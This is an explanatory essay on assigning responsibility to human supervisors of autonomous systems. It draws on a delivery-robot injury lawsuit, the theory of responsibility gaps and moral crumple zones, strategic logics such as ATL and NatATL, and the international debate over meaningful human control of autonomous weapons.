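# Formal analysis of human responsibility and meaningful human control in human-AI teams

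## What does it mean to hold the supervisor of an autonomous system responsible?

The formal analysis of human responsibility draws on moral philosophy and computer science. Researchers build logical, probabilistic and causal models of people and machines acting together to work out whether a particular person could have prevented a harm and knew enough to do so. Much of this work serves the wider ideal of meaningful human control, which means roughly that an autonomous system should respond to human reasons and that its effects should be traceable to a person who understands it.

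In the common arrangement that engineers call supervisory control, a machine drives, flies or makes deliveries while an operator, whose job is to monitor it, may intervene. The deployer is the organisation that puts the machine into use and sets the operator's task, tools and working conditions. When the machine hurts someone, the operator is often the easiest person to blame.

### A robot in a parking garage

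On 22 September 2023, a Starship Technologies food-delivery robot crossed in front of Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant working at Arizona State University. She tried to walk behind it. According to her lawsuit, as reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), the robot abruptly reversed, struck her lower leg and knocked her down. According to a police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian, company offered promo codes to apologize*, the robot started to drive away, then reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground. The officer noted a cut on her arm. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the suit also claims a spinal fracture.

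Perez is suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator. Her lawyers allege that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her path. Starship disputes liability and argues that Perez contributed to her own injuries, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, a Serbian press report. The report puts the first hearing in February 2027.

The two allegations call for different inquiries. An operator who steered the robot was driving it remotely, so her case resembles any other driver's. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes a similar case, in which a delivery robot from another company, Coco Robotics, crashed into a bus shelter after a remote operator chose to take it through. A Coco vice president blamed poor light and "operator judgment". An operator who merely failed to intervene is harder to judge. We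 would need to know whether she was watching this robot's video, whether she could see behind it, whether a stop command would have arrived in time, and whether anyone had told her that reversing was the dangerous moment.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about whether the supervisor of an autonomous system is responsible often mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

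Causal responsibility does not imply fault. Porter and colleagues require only that someone be *a* cause of the outcome. They use the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. For example, the robot's reversal, Perez's position behind it and the absence of a stop command might together have been enough to produce the fall. If the other conditions would not have been enough without the absence of a stop command, the operator's inaction was a cause. The reversal was also a cause by the same test. Other researchers treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree, measured by the share of an outcome due to one agent's contribution.

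Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Here the details of Arizona law matter. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, a business may run a delivery robot only if a human agent "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it. Press accounts turned this into a duty to monitor actively, which is more than the words require. A neighbouring provision, in FindLaw's *§ 28-1224. Operation requirements*, comes closer: someone or something must monitor or control the robot so that it does not unreasonably interfere with pedestrians and other traffic. The legislature also made the company itself the "operator" for judging compliance with traffic law, unless the employee controls the robot in a way that falls outside her job. (That is a different use of the word from the one above.)

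Someone who is legally responsible can be punished or made to pay compensation. Perez pleads negligence, for which she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. She also pleads strict product liability, for which a defective product can be enough. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong. Starship may therefore have to pay even if the person at the screen did nothing blameworthy.

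Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into two grades. An outcome is *attributable* to a person if she is its author, and others may then fairly ask her to explain herself. She is *accountable* for it, and open to blame, only if she also fell short of a duty or of a standard that others could reasonably expect her to meet.

Responsibility can also be forward-looking or backward-looking. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the forward-looking kind with a picnic where Alice is responsible for transport and Bob for the food. Backward-looking responsibility concerns an outcome that has already occurred. It is easy to infer the second from the first, moving from "you were responsible for that robot" to "you are responsible for her injury". Porter and colleagues find this inference in a UNESCO recommendation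 that liability for AI-based decisions should "always" attach to people according to their role. They reply that having the role is necessary but not sufficient, since harm can occur without any role-holder having done wrong.

### Control and knowledge

Two conditions must be met before a person in the supervisory role can be blamed for an outcome. The control condition requires that she was able to affect the outcome. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what was at stake and what she could do about it.

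Nearly everyone in the field accepts that responsibility requires some form of control, but definitions of control differ in ways that matter for an operator. For Porter and colleagues, control means that she acted voluntarily and free of undue pressure. The philosophers Braham and van Hees instead require "a reasonable opportunity to have done otherwise", along with agency and a causal link. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) starts from their account. An operator who is under no pressure but whose stop button doesn't work passes the first test, read literally, and fails the second. Formal models mostly use the second test, which seems right for a person whose whole job is to intervene.

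Responsibility also depends on what the agent knew and what it could have found out. Dastani and Yazdanpanah imagine a self-driving car turning right at a junction where a building hides a pedestrian, Alice. The car could have avoided her by going another way, but it had no information that turning right would hit her, and that ignorance may excuse it. The excuse is weaker if the car could have found out, for instance by querying another vehicle or a camera on the building. The same applies to a human operator. If her screen showed nothing behind the robot, she has an excuse, but a much weaker one if she could have opened a rear view with one click and had been trained to use it.

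### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role in an automated decision. A human is *in the loop* when the machine proposes an action and nothing happens until she approves. She is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while she watches and can interrupt. She is *out of the loop* when it acts and no one can intervene. Strictly, supervisory control means being on the loop, as the delivery robot's operator was if she was not steering. Many writers, though, use "in the loop" for anyone who monitors the machine. Engineers also use finer scales, including one with ten levels that range from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything without human input.

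These labels describe an arrangement but don't establish whether either condition is met. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that people who formally make the final decision may stop exercising judgement and "just rubber-stamp" what the machine suggests. An operator on the loop whose stop command arrives after the collision had no more ability to prevent it than an operator out of the loop.

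### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that some machines create a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody meets the conditions of responsibility. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies in the manual what the device will do. Because the device is predictable, control passes to the user, who accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Machines that learn while in use upset this division, because the operator did not choose the behaviour and the manufacturer could not predict it. In one of his examples, which is close to the Arizona case, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop because galloping saves battery, then runs into a small child. Matthias doubted that anyone, whether maker or parents, could justly be held responsible for the injury.

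In Matthias's first example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would blame the technician and society would bear the loss. The example involves no machine learning, so delay and poor visibility are enough to prevent control, and remote supervisors of ordinary machines can face both.

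Several philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists, or think it rare. Porter and colleagues collect their replies. Some hold that people higher up, such as military commanders, keep enough control to be responsible. Others think that machines can themselves be responsible in a thin sense, with retraining as the sanction. A third group accepts that machines sometimes behave in ways nobody foresaw, but traces the harm to whoever voluntarily took the risk of deploying them. Blame then depends on whether the deployers showed the people at risk the regard those people could reasonably expect. This last reply seems the strongest. Matthias himself concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be answerable for selling a learning lift without advertising its dangers. But that covers only the decision to sell, and doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular accident.

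The dispute makes clear that a proof of a responsibility gap must cover everyone involved: the engineers, managers and executives, as well as the operator, must each fail a condition for responsibility. Reed and colleagues describe an awkward intermediate case in AI supply chains, where developers know the limits of their models and customers know how they will use them, but neither group knows both. In a sense, both conditions are met, but by different people.

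### The moral crumple zone

Matthias thought that closing a responsibility gap by putting a person in charge of every machine would often defeat the purpose, because nobody would need the machine if a human expert were available for each one. Deployers still appoint supervisors, often one for many machines, and this creates the opposite danger that a person with limited control over an automated system takes the moral and legal blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

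Elish's leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of a crucial water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish does not deny that the operators made matters worse. In the terms above, they were causally responsible but lacked knowledge that the designers of the control room had failed to give them. Because she chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, they show that it occurs but give little evidence of how often.

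Porter and colleagues add that it is correct to blame an operator who meets both conditions, but unjust to blame her alone if designers and managers also meet them.

### What a formal model contains

A formal model is a small world with every relevant feature written down. It typically has these parts:

- a set of agents, here the operator, the robot and the pedestrian;
- a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment;
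- the actions open to each agent in each state;
- a transition rule, which gives the next state for every combination of actions;
- for each agent, a record of which states look the same to her.

A toy model of the parking garage case needs two starting states. In both, the robot is about to reverse, and the operator can either wait or stop it. The facts in this model are invented because the real ones are disputed.

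| Starting state | Operator waits | Operator stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| *q*₁: a pedestrian is behind the robot | injury | no injury, late delivery |
| *q*₂: nobody is behind the robot | delivery on time | no injury, late delivery |

If the operator has a rear camera, she can tell *q*₁ from *q*₂. If she waits and the robot hits someone, she could have prevented the injury and knew when to act. If the radio link is so slow that a stop command arrives too late, the top right entry becomes "injury". The control condition then fails, because nothing she does changes the outcome. If the link works normally but she has no camera, she cannot tell the two states apart. Stopping would still have saved the pedestrian, but she could not have known that this was the time to stop.

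In the third version, the blind operator could still follow the rule "stop the robot whenever it is about to reverse", which would prevent every injury but make every delivery late. So in one sense she could have prevented the harm. Whether that is the right sense depends on how ability is defined. Whether she *ought* to have followed the rule is a separate question, which depends on what her employer could fairly ask of her.

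A formal model is useful mainly because it separates claims that a verbal judgement combines. Someone who says "she should have stopped it" claims that a stop was possible, that it would have worked, that the supervisor could see the need for it, and that stopping was her duty. The model represents the first three separately, so people can dispute each one and check it against logs and camera angles. An analyst can also change one of them to see whether the verdict changes, or apply the same test to a deployer who left out a camera. With twenty robots and a hundred time steps, a computer can search more combinations than a person could keep track of.

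Dastani and Yazdanpanah distinguish two types of model. Event-oriented models start from what happened and identify the smallest set of events without which the outcome would not have occurred. Agent-oriented models start from what people, alone or in groups, were able to bring about or avoid. Agent-oriented models are better suited to judging an operator, since operators are usually faulted for failing to act.

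The supervisor's duty comes from outside the model. Porter and colleagues hold that a role is fair only if it is clear, suited to a real need, feasible and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A model can help assess feasibility and can reveal some conflicts. For example, they consider it unfeasible for a person to take over a self-driving car safely in under ten seconds. But a model cannot determine how many late deliveries are acceptable to keep a pedestrian safe, or which precautions a low-paid remote worker owes to strangers.

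Analysts also need to justify their choice of agents. An analyst who models only the operator, the robot and the pedestrian cannot find the deployer responsible, and this omission builds a moral crumple zone into the model. The mathematics does not distinguish people from programs. Dastani and Yazdanpanah apply their conditions to a car's software, whereas Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, so a result that "the robot is responsible" needs careful interpretation. Dastani and Yazdanpanah leave the final assignment of responsibility to the courts, which they think will need automated reasoning tools.

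## How does a logic decide whether an operator could have prevented a harm?

The operator in the parking garage has no rear camera, but she could still stop the robot every time it is about to reverse, and then nobody would get hurt. Logicians have several exact definitions of whether this means she was able to prevent the injury, and these definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same accident.

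### Strategies and what an operator can tell apart

Most answers start from a *concurrent game structure*, the same kind of model as the garage table but extended over many steps. At each step, all the agents choose their actions at the same time. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent an action for every state.

In 2002 Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for reasoning about these structures. Its main operator is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means "the agents in A have a strategy to ensure". A letter after it gives the timing, with F for "now or at some later time" and G for "always from now on". Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, give the example ⟨⟨cust⟩⟩F *ticket*, which means that a customer can ensure they eventually get a ticket. For the garage, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬*injury* means that the operator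 has a strategy under which no injury ever happens (¬ stands for "not").

A strategy ensures an outcome only if it works whatever the other agents do, however unlikely or perverse their actions. If a colleague could cancel the operator's stop command, the operator has no such strategy, even if the colleague has never cancelled one.

When some states look the same to an agent, the modeller admits only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states she cannot tell apart. Without this restriction, people would count as able to do things they cannot do. An operator with no rear view can follow the strategy "always stop" but not "stop the robot only when a pedestrian is behind it", even though both are functions from states to actions.

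### Responsibility as an ability that went unused

Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, turn this notion of ability into a definition of backward-looking responsibility. A group of agents Γ (possibly a single person) is responsible for a harm φ, given the sequence of states that led up to it, if:

- φ holds in the final state;
- in some earlier state of the sequence, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G ¬φ was true, with uniform strategies only;
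- no smaller group inside Γ had the same power in that state.

The third clause excludes anyone the group does not need to prevent the harm. A story about four community leaders who visit a king shows why the definition applies to groups. N and E carry 1 and 3 grams of poison, and W and S carry 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of one cancels a gram of the other, and 4 grams of either will kill. All four drop their pills into the king's wine, and he dies of 4 grams of surplus antidote. None of them could have saved him alone, because the outcome also depended on what the others did. Four minimal groups could have: N with S, E with S, W with S, and N, E and W together.

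The second clause can be met at any earlier state, so an operator who had no chance to prevent the harm in the last ten seconds is still responsible if she could have refused the launch an hour before. The clause also assumes that the judge knows every state the system passed through, but real investigators' logs have gaps. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest, as future work, a cautious judge who holds a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence.

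A less obvious problem concerns what the agent knew. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) discusses drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob must pick left or right. Suppose the long straw is on the left and Bob picks right. "Pick left" was a uniform strategy, since it prescribes the same action wherever the long straw is, and it would have worked. But Bob could not have known that, and it seems absurd to hold him responsible for losing. The 2019 definition, as written, does hold him responsible, because it tests the strategy only from the state that actually occurred.

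Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) solve this problem in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*. For what they call strategic backward responsibility, the strategy must succeed from every state that the agent could not distinguish from the actual one. "Pick left" fails if the long straw is on the right, so Bob is not responsible in this sense. They keep a second, causal notion for people who made a difference without knowing it. It holds everyone else's strategy fixed and ignores what the agent knew. In their firing squad example, ten marksmen know that exactly one rifle holds a live round, but not which one. The man with the live round is causally responsible for the death on his own. Strategic responsibility falls only on the ten together, because they could have been certain of saving the prisoner only if all of them held fire.

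For judging an operator the stricter test is the better one, and the next example depends on it.

### A drone operator who cannot see the hazard

In this invented example, an operator supervises delivery drones. At one point in each flight, she can let the drone continue or stop it. If she stops it, it lands safely without delivering the parcel. In the hazardous state, an unmapped power line hangs across the route, and the drone will hit it if it continues. In the safe state, the route is clear. Her screen looks the same in both states.

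With two states and two actions there are four possible strategies.

| Strategy | Hazardous flight | Safe flight | Uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | crash | delivery | yes |
| Always stop | no crash | no delivery | yes |
| Stop only hazardous flights | no crash | delivery | no |
| Stop only safe flights | crash | no delivery | no |

Now a hazardous flight arrives, the operator lets it continue, and it crashes. If the harm is the crash alone, the strategy "always stop" is uniform and prevents it from both states, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬*crash* was true. She is therefore responsible, even under the stricter definition of Baier and colleagues.

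That verdict is too easy to reach, because the same reasoning would make nearly any operator with a working stop button responsible, however carefully she worked and however little she could see. It also leaves out that her job was not to stop every drone.

The operator's duty to deliver can be included by defining *failure* as either a crash or a safe flight that does not complete its delivery, then asking whether ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬*failure* was true. "Always continue" fails on hazardous flights and "always stop" fails on safe ones. Only the third strategy avoids both failures, but she cannot carry it out because it is not uniform. She is therefore not responsible under the definition.

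The operator is cleared only under the stricter test. If we check strategies only from the hazardous state, "always stop" passes because it misses no safe flights from there, and she is responsible again. The duty is an addition to the framework of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, who leave organisational obligations to future work. With this duty, she is cleared only of failing to prevent the crash while also doing her job. One could object that she should have put preventing the crash ahead of her job. That objection would be strong if half the flights were hazardous but weak if only one in a million were. Plain ATL cannot express this difference because it contains no probabilities.

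Now suppose an alarm sounds on every hazardous flight and on no others. The operator can then tell the two states apart, so the third strategy, stopping when the alarm sounds and otherwise continuing, becomes uniform. If the alarm sounds early enough for a stop to work, she can again prevent the crash, and if she lets the drone continue anyway, she is responsible for the crash with or without the duty.

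Real alarms are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is wrong once in a thousand soundings. When it sounds, the operator cannot tell whether it is true or false, and stopping for a false alarm prevents a safe flight from making its delivery. Strictly, then, she again has no strategy that avoids every failure, so under this logic an operator who ignores an alarm that is right 999 times out of 1,000 is not responsible. I doubt anyone would accept that. The problem comes from treating "could have ensured" as all or nothing, and it is one reason to want logics that include probability. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that combines probability with strategic power, time and knowledge.

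The model should also include the deployer, which decides before any flight whether to fit the perfect alarm. Suppose it decided not to. The operator alone had no strategy to avoid failure, and neither did the deployer, since the operator might have ignored the alarm. Together they could have avoided failure by fitting the alarm and obeying it, so the pair is a responsible group and neither member is responsible individually. This seems unfair to the operator, who did nothing wrong, and a numerical share of responsibility would have to reflect that. If the deployer could also have chosen a drone that lands by itself whenever a hazard appears, completes every other flight, and gives the operator no way to intervene, then it could have avoided failure by itself, and it alone is responsible.

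### Making a harm happen and letting it happen

The operator did not cause the crash in the way a saboteur would, and the definitions of responsibility in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) reflect this difference. LTLf is a logic for describing finite sequences of events. An agent plays against an "environment", which represents everything the agent does not control.

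An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if its choice forced the outcome whatever the environment did. It is *passively* responsible if the outcome occurred and, with the environment's behaviour held fixed, a different choice would have avoided it. For example, a robot that must keep a plant alive doesn't water it, no rain falls, and the plant dies. The robot is not actively responsible, because rain could have saved the plant, but it is passively responsible, because watering the plant would have saved it even without rain.

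By these definitions, the drone operator is passively responsible for the crash, as operators who fail to intervene usually are. De Giacomo and colleagues consider passive responsibility a weak notion and strengthen it by asking whether the agent has an excuse. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against. An agent is *inexcusably* responsible if a strategy that dominates the one it chose would have avoided the outcome. Not knowing what the environment would do is then no excuse, because the dominating strategy was at least as good in every case and better in this one.

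This gives a more satisfying reading of the drone case than a plain acquittal:

- If only crashes count, "always stop" dominates "always continue", and she has no excuse.
- If missed deliveries count too, each of the two strategies succeeds where the other fails, so neither dominates. She is passively responsible and has an excuse.
- With a perfect alarm, "stop when it sounds" dominates "always continue", and the excuse is gone.

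Under the dominance version, unlike the ATL version, an operator can be responsible without having had a strategy that always works, if they picked a plainly worse option. But an operator with an unreliable alarm is still excused at any error rate above zero. Stopping on an alarm does worse than continuing whenever the alarm is false, so neither option dominates.

Investigators also have to decide what "holding the environment fixed" means when all they have is a log. A log records what the environment did, but not what it would have done had the operator acted differently, for instance whether the gust that brought the drone down would also have caught it on another route. In this case, De Giacomo and colleagues attribute passive responsibility if at least one behaviour of the environment consistent with the log would make the agent responsible. This standard is easy to meet, so it is suitable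 for deciding whom to question, but I think it is too weak for deciding whom to punish.

They also define *anticipated* responsibility, which an agent could incur by a choice it has not yet made. Before the alarm arrives, both of the operator's uniform strategies expose her to this responsibility, one for crashes and the other for undelivered parcels, and an employer could find this out before the first flight.

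### Strategies simple enough for a person

A uniform strategy can still be far too difficult for any person to carry out. Suppose the drone has no alarm, but four readings on the screen jointly reveal the hazard. The safe and hazardous states no longer look the same, so a strategy that stops all and only the hazardous flights is now uniform. A tired operator on the fortieth flight of her shift may still be unable to apply it. Realistic systems have millions of states, and a strategy in ATL is any function from states to actions, including functions that nobody could write down.

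*Natural strategies* exclude these. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", ending in a default action. The person goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies. In the version Jamroga and colleagues use, the conditions may mention only what the agent can observe, so the strategy is automatically uniform. The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting brackets. The logic NatATL adds a bound k to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which then means "the agents in A have a strategy of complexity at most k to ensure". For a ticket system, it is more useful to know that the customer can get a ticket with a strategy of complexity at most 10 than to know only that some strategy would get her one.

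*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) gives a strategy for a coffee machine. The strategy is to select if there is no coffee, nothing selected, nothing paid and no error, to pay if something is selected, and otherwise to do nothing. The first condition takes 11 symbols (four facts, four negations and three "ands"), and the second condition and the default take one each, for a total of 13.

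For the drone the same count gives:

- "Always stop" has complexity 1.
- "If the alarm sounds, stop; otherwise continue" has complexity 2.
- "If there are gusts and the battery is low, or the position is drifting and the drone is not over open ground, stop; otherwise continue" has complexity 9.

With a bound of 5, the operator with the alarm can do her job but the operator with the four readings can't, although both have all the information they need. NatATL doesn't define responsibility, but we can replace ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ in the definition above with NatATL's bounded version. The operator with the four readings is then no longer responsible once we take the duty to deliver into account.

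The program built by Aruta and colleagues tries the simplest strategies first and moves to longer ones only if those fail. Any strategy it finds is therefore the simplest that achieves the goal, and a designer could use its length as a rough measure of how hard the operator's job is.

The bound k is only a rough measure of what a person can do. Jamroga and colleagues cite evidence on how people learn concepts to support the use of short rules, but the modeller must choose k, and the logic does not relate it to an operator's fatigue or training. The complexity count also depends on how finely the modeller divides the task. In Jamroga and colleagues' study of an electronic voting system, checking a receipt's serial number can be modelled as one action or as a series of symbol-by-symbol comparisons. They recommend the finer model because long numbers are harder to compare than short ones. An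 analyst could therefore make an operator appear able to have prevented a harm by choosing a coarse model.

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, December 2025) extends the idea in a logic called HumanATL, which keeps the complexity bound k and adds a budget b. Each action has a cost, which reduces the budget, and nothing refills it. If a camera check costs 1 and the operator has a budget of 5, she can check five flights, so a strategy that requires a sixth check is not available to her.

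HumanATL also replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1, so that "the drone is at a safe distance" might hold to degree 0.7. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" the larger. The value of an ability is the degree the agents can guarantee in the worst case with the best strategy their resources allow.

Both additions make the model of people more realistic, but they have limits. The attention budget does not recover after a break, as real attention does, so it fits a single emergency better than a shift. The degrees are meant to reflect the uncertainty of human perception, but they measure how true a statement is in a given state and do not represent uncertainty about which state one is in. The published definition has no indistinguishability relation, and conditions may mention any fact in the model. To represent the drone operator's blindness in HumanATL, a modeller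 would have to restrict conditions to observable facts again. Someone would also have to decide what degree of ability is enough for responsibility.

A computer can feasibly check these properties if the bounds k and b are small. When both are fixed, the time needed to check HumanATL formulas grows only polynomially with the size of the model. If they can vary, the problem becomes as hard as checking responsibility under the 2019 definition, which in the worst case means searching through exponentially many uniform strategies.

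### Chains of decisions

Many harms depend on the actions of several agents. For example, a planner approves a route, software picks the altitude, and an operator watches. Several results from 2025 concern when such a chain must contain a responsibility gap. In these results, an agent is responsible if, at some point, it alone could have guaranteed that the outcome would not happen.

Naumov and Tao study procedures that end in a yes or a no, such as the rule for launching American Minuteman missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn keys placed 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If the President declines to authorise a retaliatory strike, nobody could have guaranteed a launch, so nobody is responsible for the lack of one, which Naumov and Tao define as a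 responsibility gap.

They prove that, when everyone knows everything that has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. This means that every path through the procedure includes a moment when one agent can guarantee either outcome, yes or no. The agent can differ from path to path. A dean who may decide a question herself or hand it to a committee has this power at the start, so she is responsible for whatever the committee decides.

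When agents lack information, an agent counts as responsible only if it also knew how to prevent the outcome, and the equivalence no longer holds. A knowing dictator on every path is enough to rule out gaps but is not necessary. Ruling out gaps requires every path to have an agent that knows how to guarantee one answer and has a strategy, which it may not know, for guaranteeing the other.

The theorem limits shared oversight less than it seems to, because it requires a responsible agent for *every* outcome, including good ones, and after an accident we only need one for the harm. The missile procedure has no dictator anywhere, yet three people are responsible for every launch. The theorem also holds only for two-way decisions. Naumov and Tao give a procedure with a third option, "maybe", that has no dictator and no responsibility gap, because one agent can prevent any particular outcome.

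In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider only harm. They specify which combinations of actions are unacceptable and ask who is responsible when one occurs. The list could easily include failures of a duty to deliver parcels. Each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier agents did.

A responsibility gap often closes when agents act in sequence. In one example, three dancers must send a man and a woman to a ceremony in matching colours. If they choose costumes independently, nobody is individually responsible for a mismatch. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the two men, so she alone is responsible for a mismatch. But sequence doesn't always help. In many American states a condemned prisoner lives only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. If the board refuses first and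 an innocent man is executed, neither is responsible, because neither could individually have prevented his death. The board's support would not have guaranteed his life, and the governor could not save him once the board had refused.

An abort command that works only if both the software and the operator approve it has this structure. If the software rejects the command first, neither the software nor the operator could have guaranteed a stop alone.

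One could reply that the board and the governor are each actively responsible, because each one's refusal guaranteed the execution whatever the other did. The theorems leave out this form of responsibility. *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) proves that responsibility as unused ability can be defined in terms of active responsibility, but active responsibility cannot be defined in terms of unused ability. So when an outcome counts as a gap under the theorems, there may still be people who actively brought the harm about.

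Jiang and Naumov also prove a limit on checking procedures whose rules are given as a compact formula, as they would be for any large system. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method can decide in general whether such a sequential procedure is free of gaps, or whether it ever makes two agents responsible at once. A small chain is still easy to check by hand.

When no one is responsible for a harm, someone may be responsible for the fact that no one is. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that never gets reviewed. If it was assigned to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If it wasn't assigned to anyone, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer, which they call second-order responsibility. They prove that when n agents act in turn, someone is always responsible at some order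 up to n.

But all these theorems include machines as well as humans among the agents that can be responsible. Jiang and Naumov remark in a footnote that, at present, the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If machines cannot bear responsibility themselves, the results would have to be checked again.

A stricter version of Naumov and Tao's equivalence follows from the same proof, though they don't state it. With full information and a yes-or-no decision, every outcome has a responsible *human* if and only if every path includes a moment when some human could have guaranteed either outcome. An operator who can only abort doesn't meet this condition, because she can guarantee that the drone won't fly on but not that the parcel arrives. She may still be responsible for the crashes, which is usually what matters.

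The higher-order guarantee fails if only humans can be held responsible. In one example, an operator decides whether to approve a delivery flight, and the software then chooses the path. Crashes and undelivered parcels both count as failures. If she refuses, the parcel is undelivered, and if she approves, the software may fly into a power line. The theorem holds when software counts as a responsible agent, because the software acts last and could have avoided the failure. If software is excluded, no human is responsible at any order, because nothing the operator could do would have guaranteed a good outcome. Assigning responsibility to the manufacturer helps only if the manufacturer is in the model and had a strategy of its own, such as shipping software that avoids power lines.

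Reversing the order solves this problem. If the software proposes a path and the operator then sees it and can replace it with a safe one, she can guarantee a good outcome, and a crash is her responsibility. This is the formal case for putting a person last in the chain. It assumes that whoever acts later knows what came before and what will follow from it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues, in their 2022 position paper, warn that people cannot always tell which part of a system to take over, or when. An operator who sees the proposed path on her map but not the power line is in the same position as Bob with the straws.

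## What does meaningful human control require, and can it be written as formulas?

Meaningful human control is a standard for the machine, the people around it and the rules they work under, taken together. For example, a drone operator may have no strategy for preventing a crash, yet people may still control the whole arrangement well because someone chose the routes carefully and built a drone that lands when it should. Philosophers have stated the standard as two conditions, and engineers have tried to turn these into design properties, scores and questionnaires.

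### From the weapons debate to a theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the phrase to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, in 2013. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over each attack.

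Governments took more interest in meaningful human control than in calls for an outright ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute this to the phrase being easy to understand and vague enough for opponents to agree on. It also let diplomats stop arguing about which weapons are "autonomous", a debate that was making little progress. Britain's defence ministry counted only weapons that can understand "higher level intent", which no machine could do, while the American definition arguably covers landmines.

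States have endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but have not agreed on what makes control meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that people must always keep three roles: stopping a weapon that goes wrong, being accountable for the attack, and making the moral decision to use force.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument but left the instrument's legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn these elements into a treaty.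 About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

The review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The coalition Stop Killer Robots still wants a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). But there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons that could define meaningful human control.

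The most influential attempt at a definition is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They also think that being in the loop is not enough, since a person's whole task might be to press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions do affect the outcome may not understand what the system can do, or may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances.

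### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it. Guidance control requires that the process behind the action, which they call the mechanism, be her own and moderately responsive to reasons.

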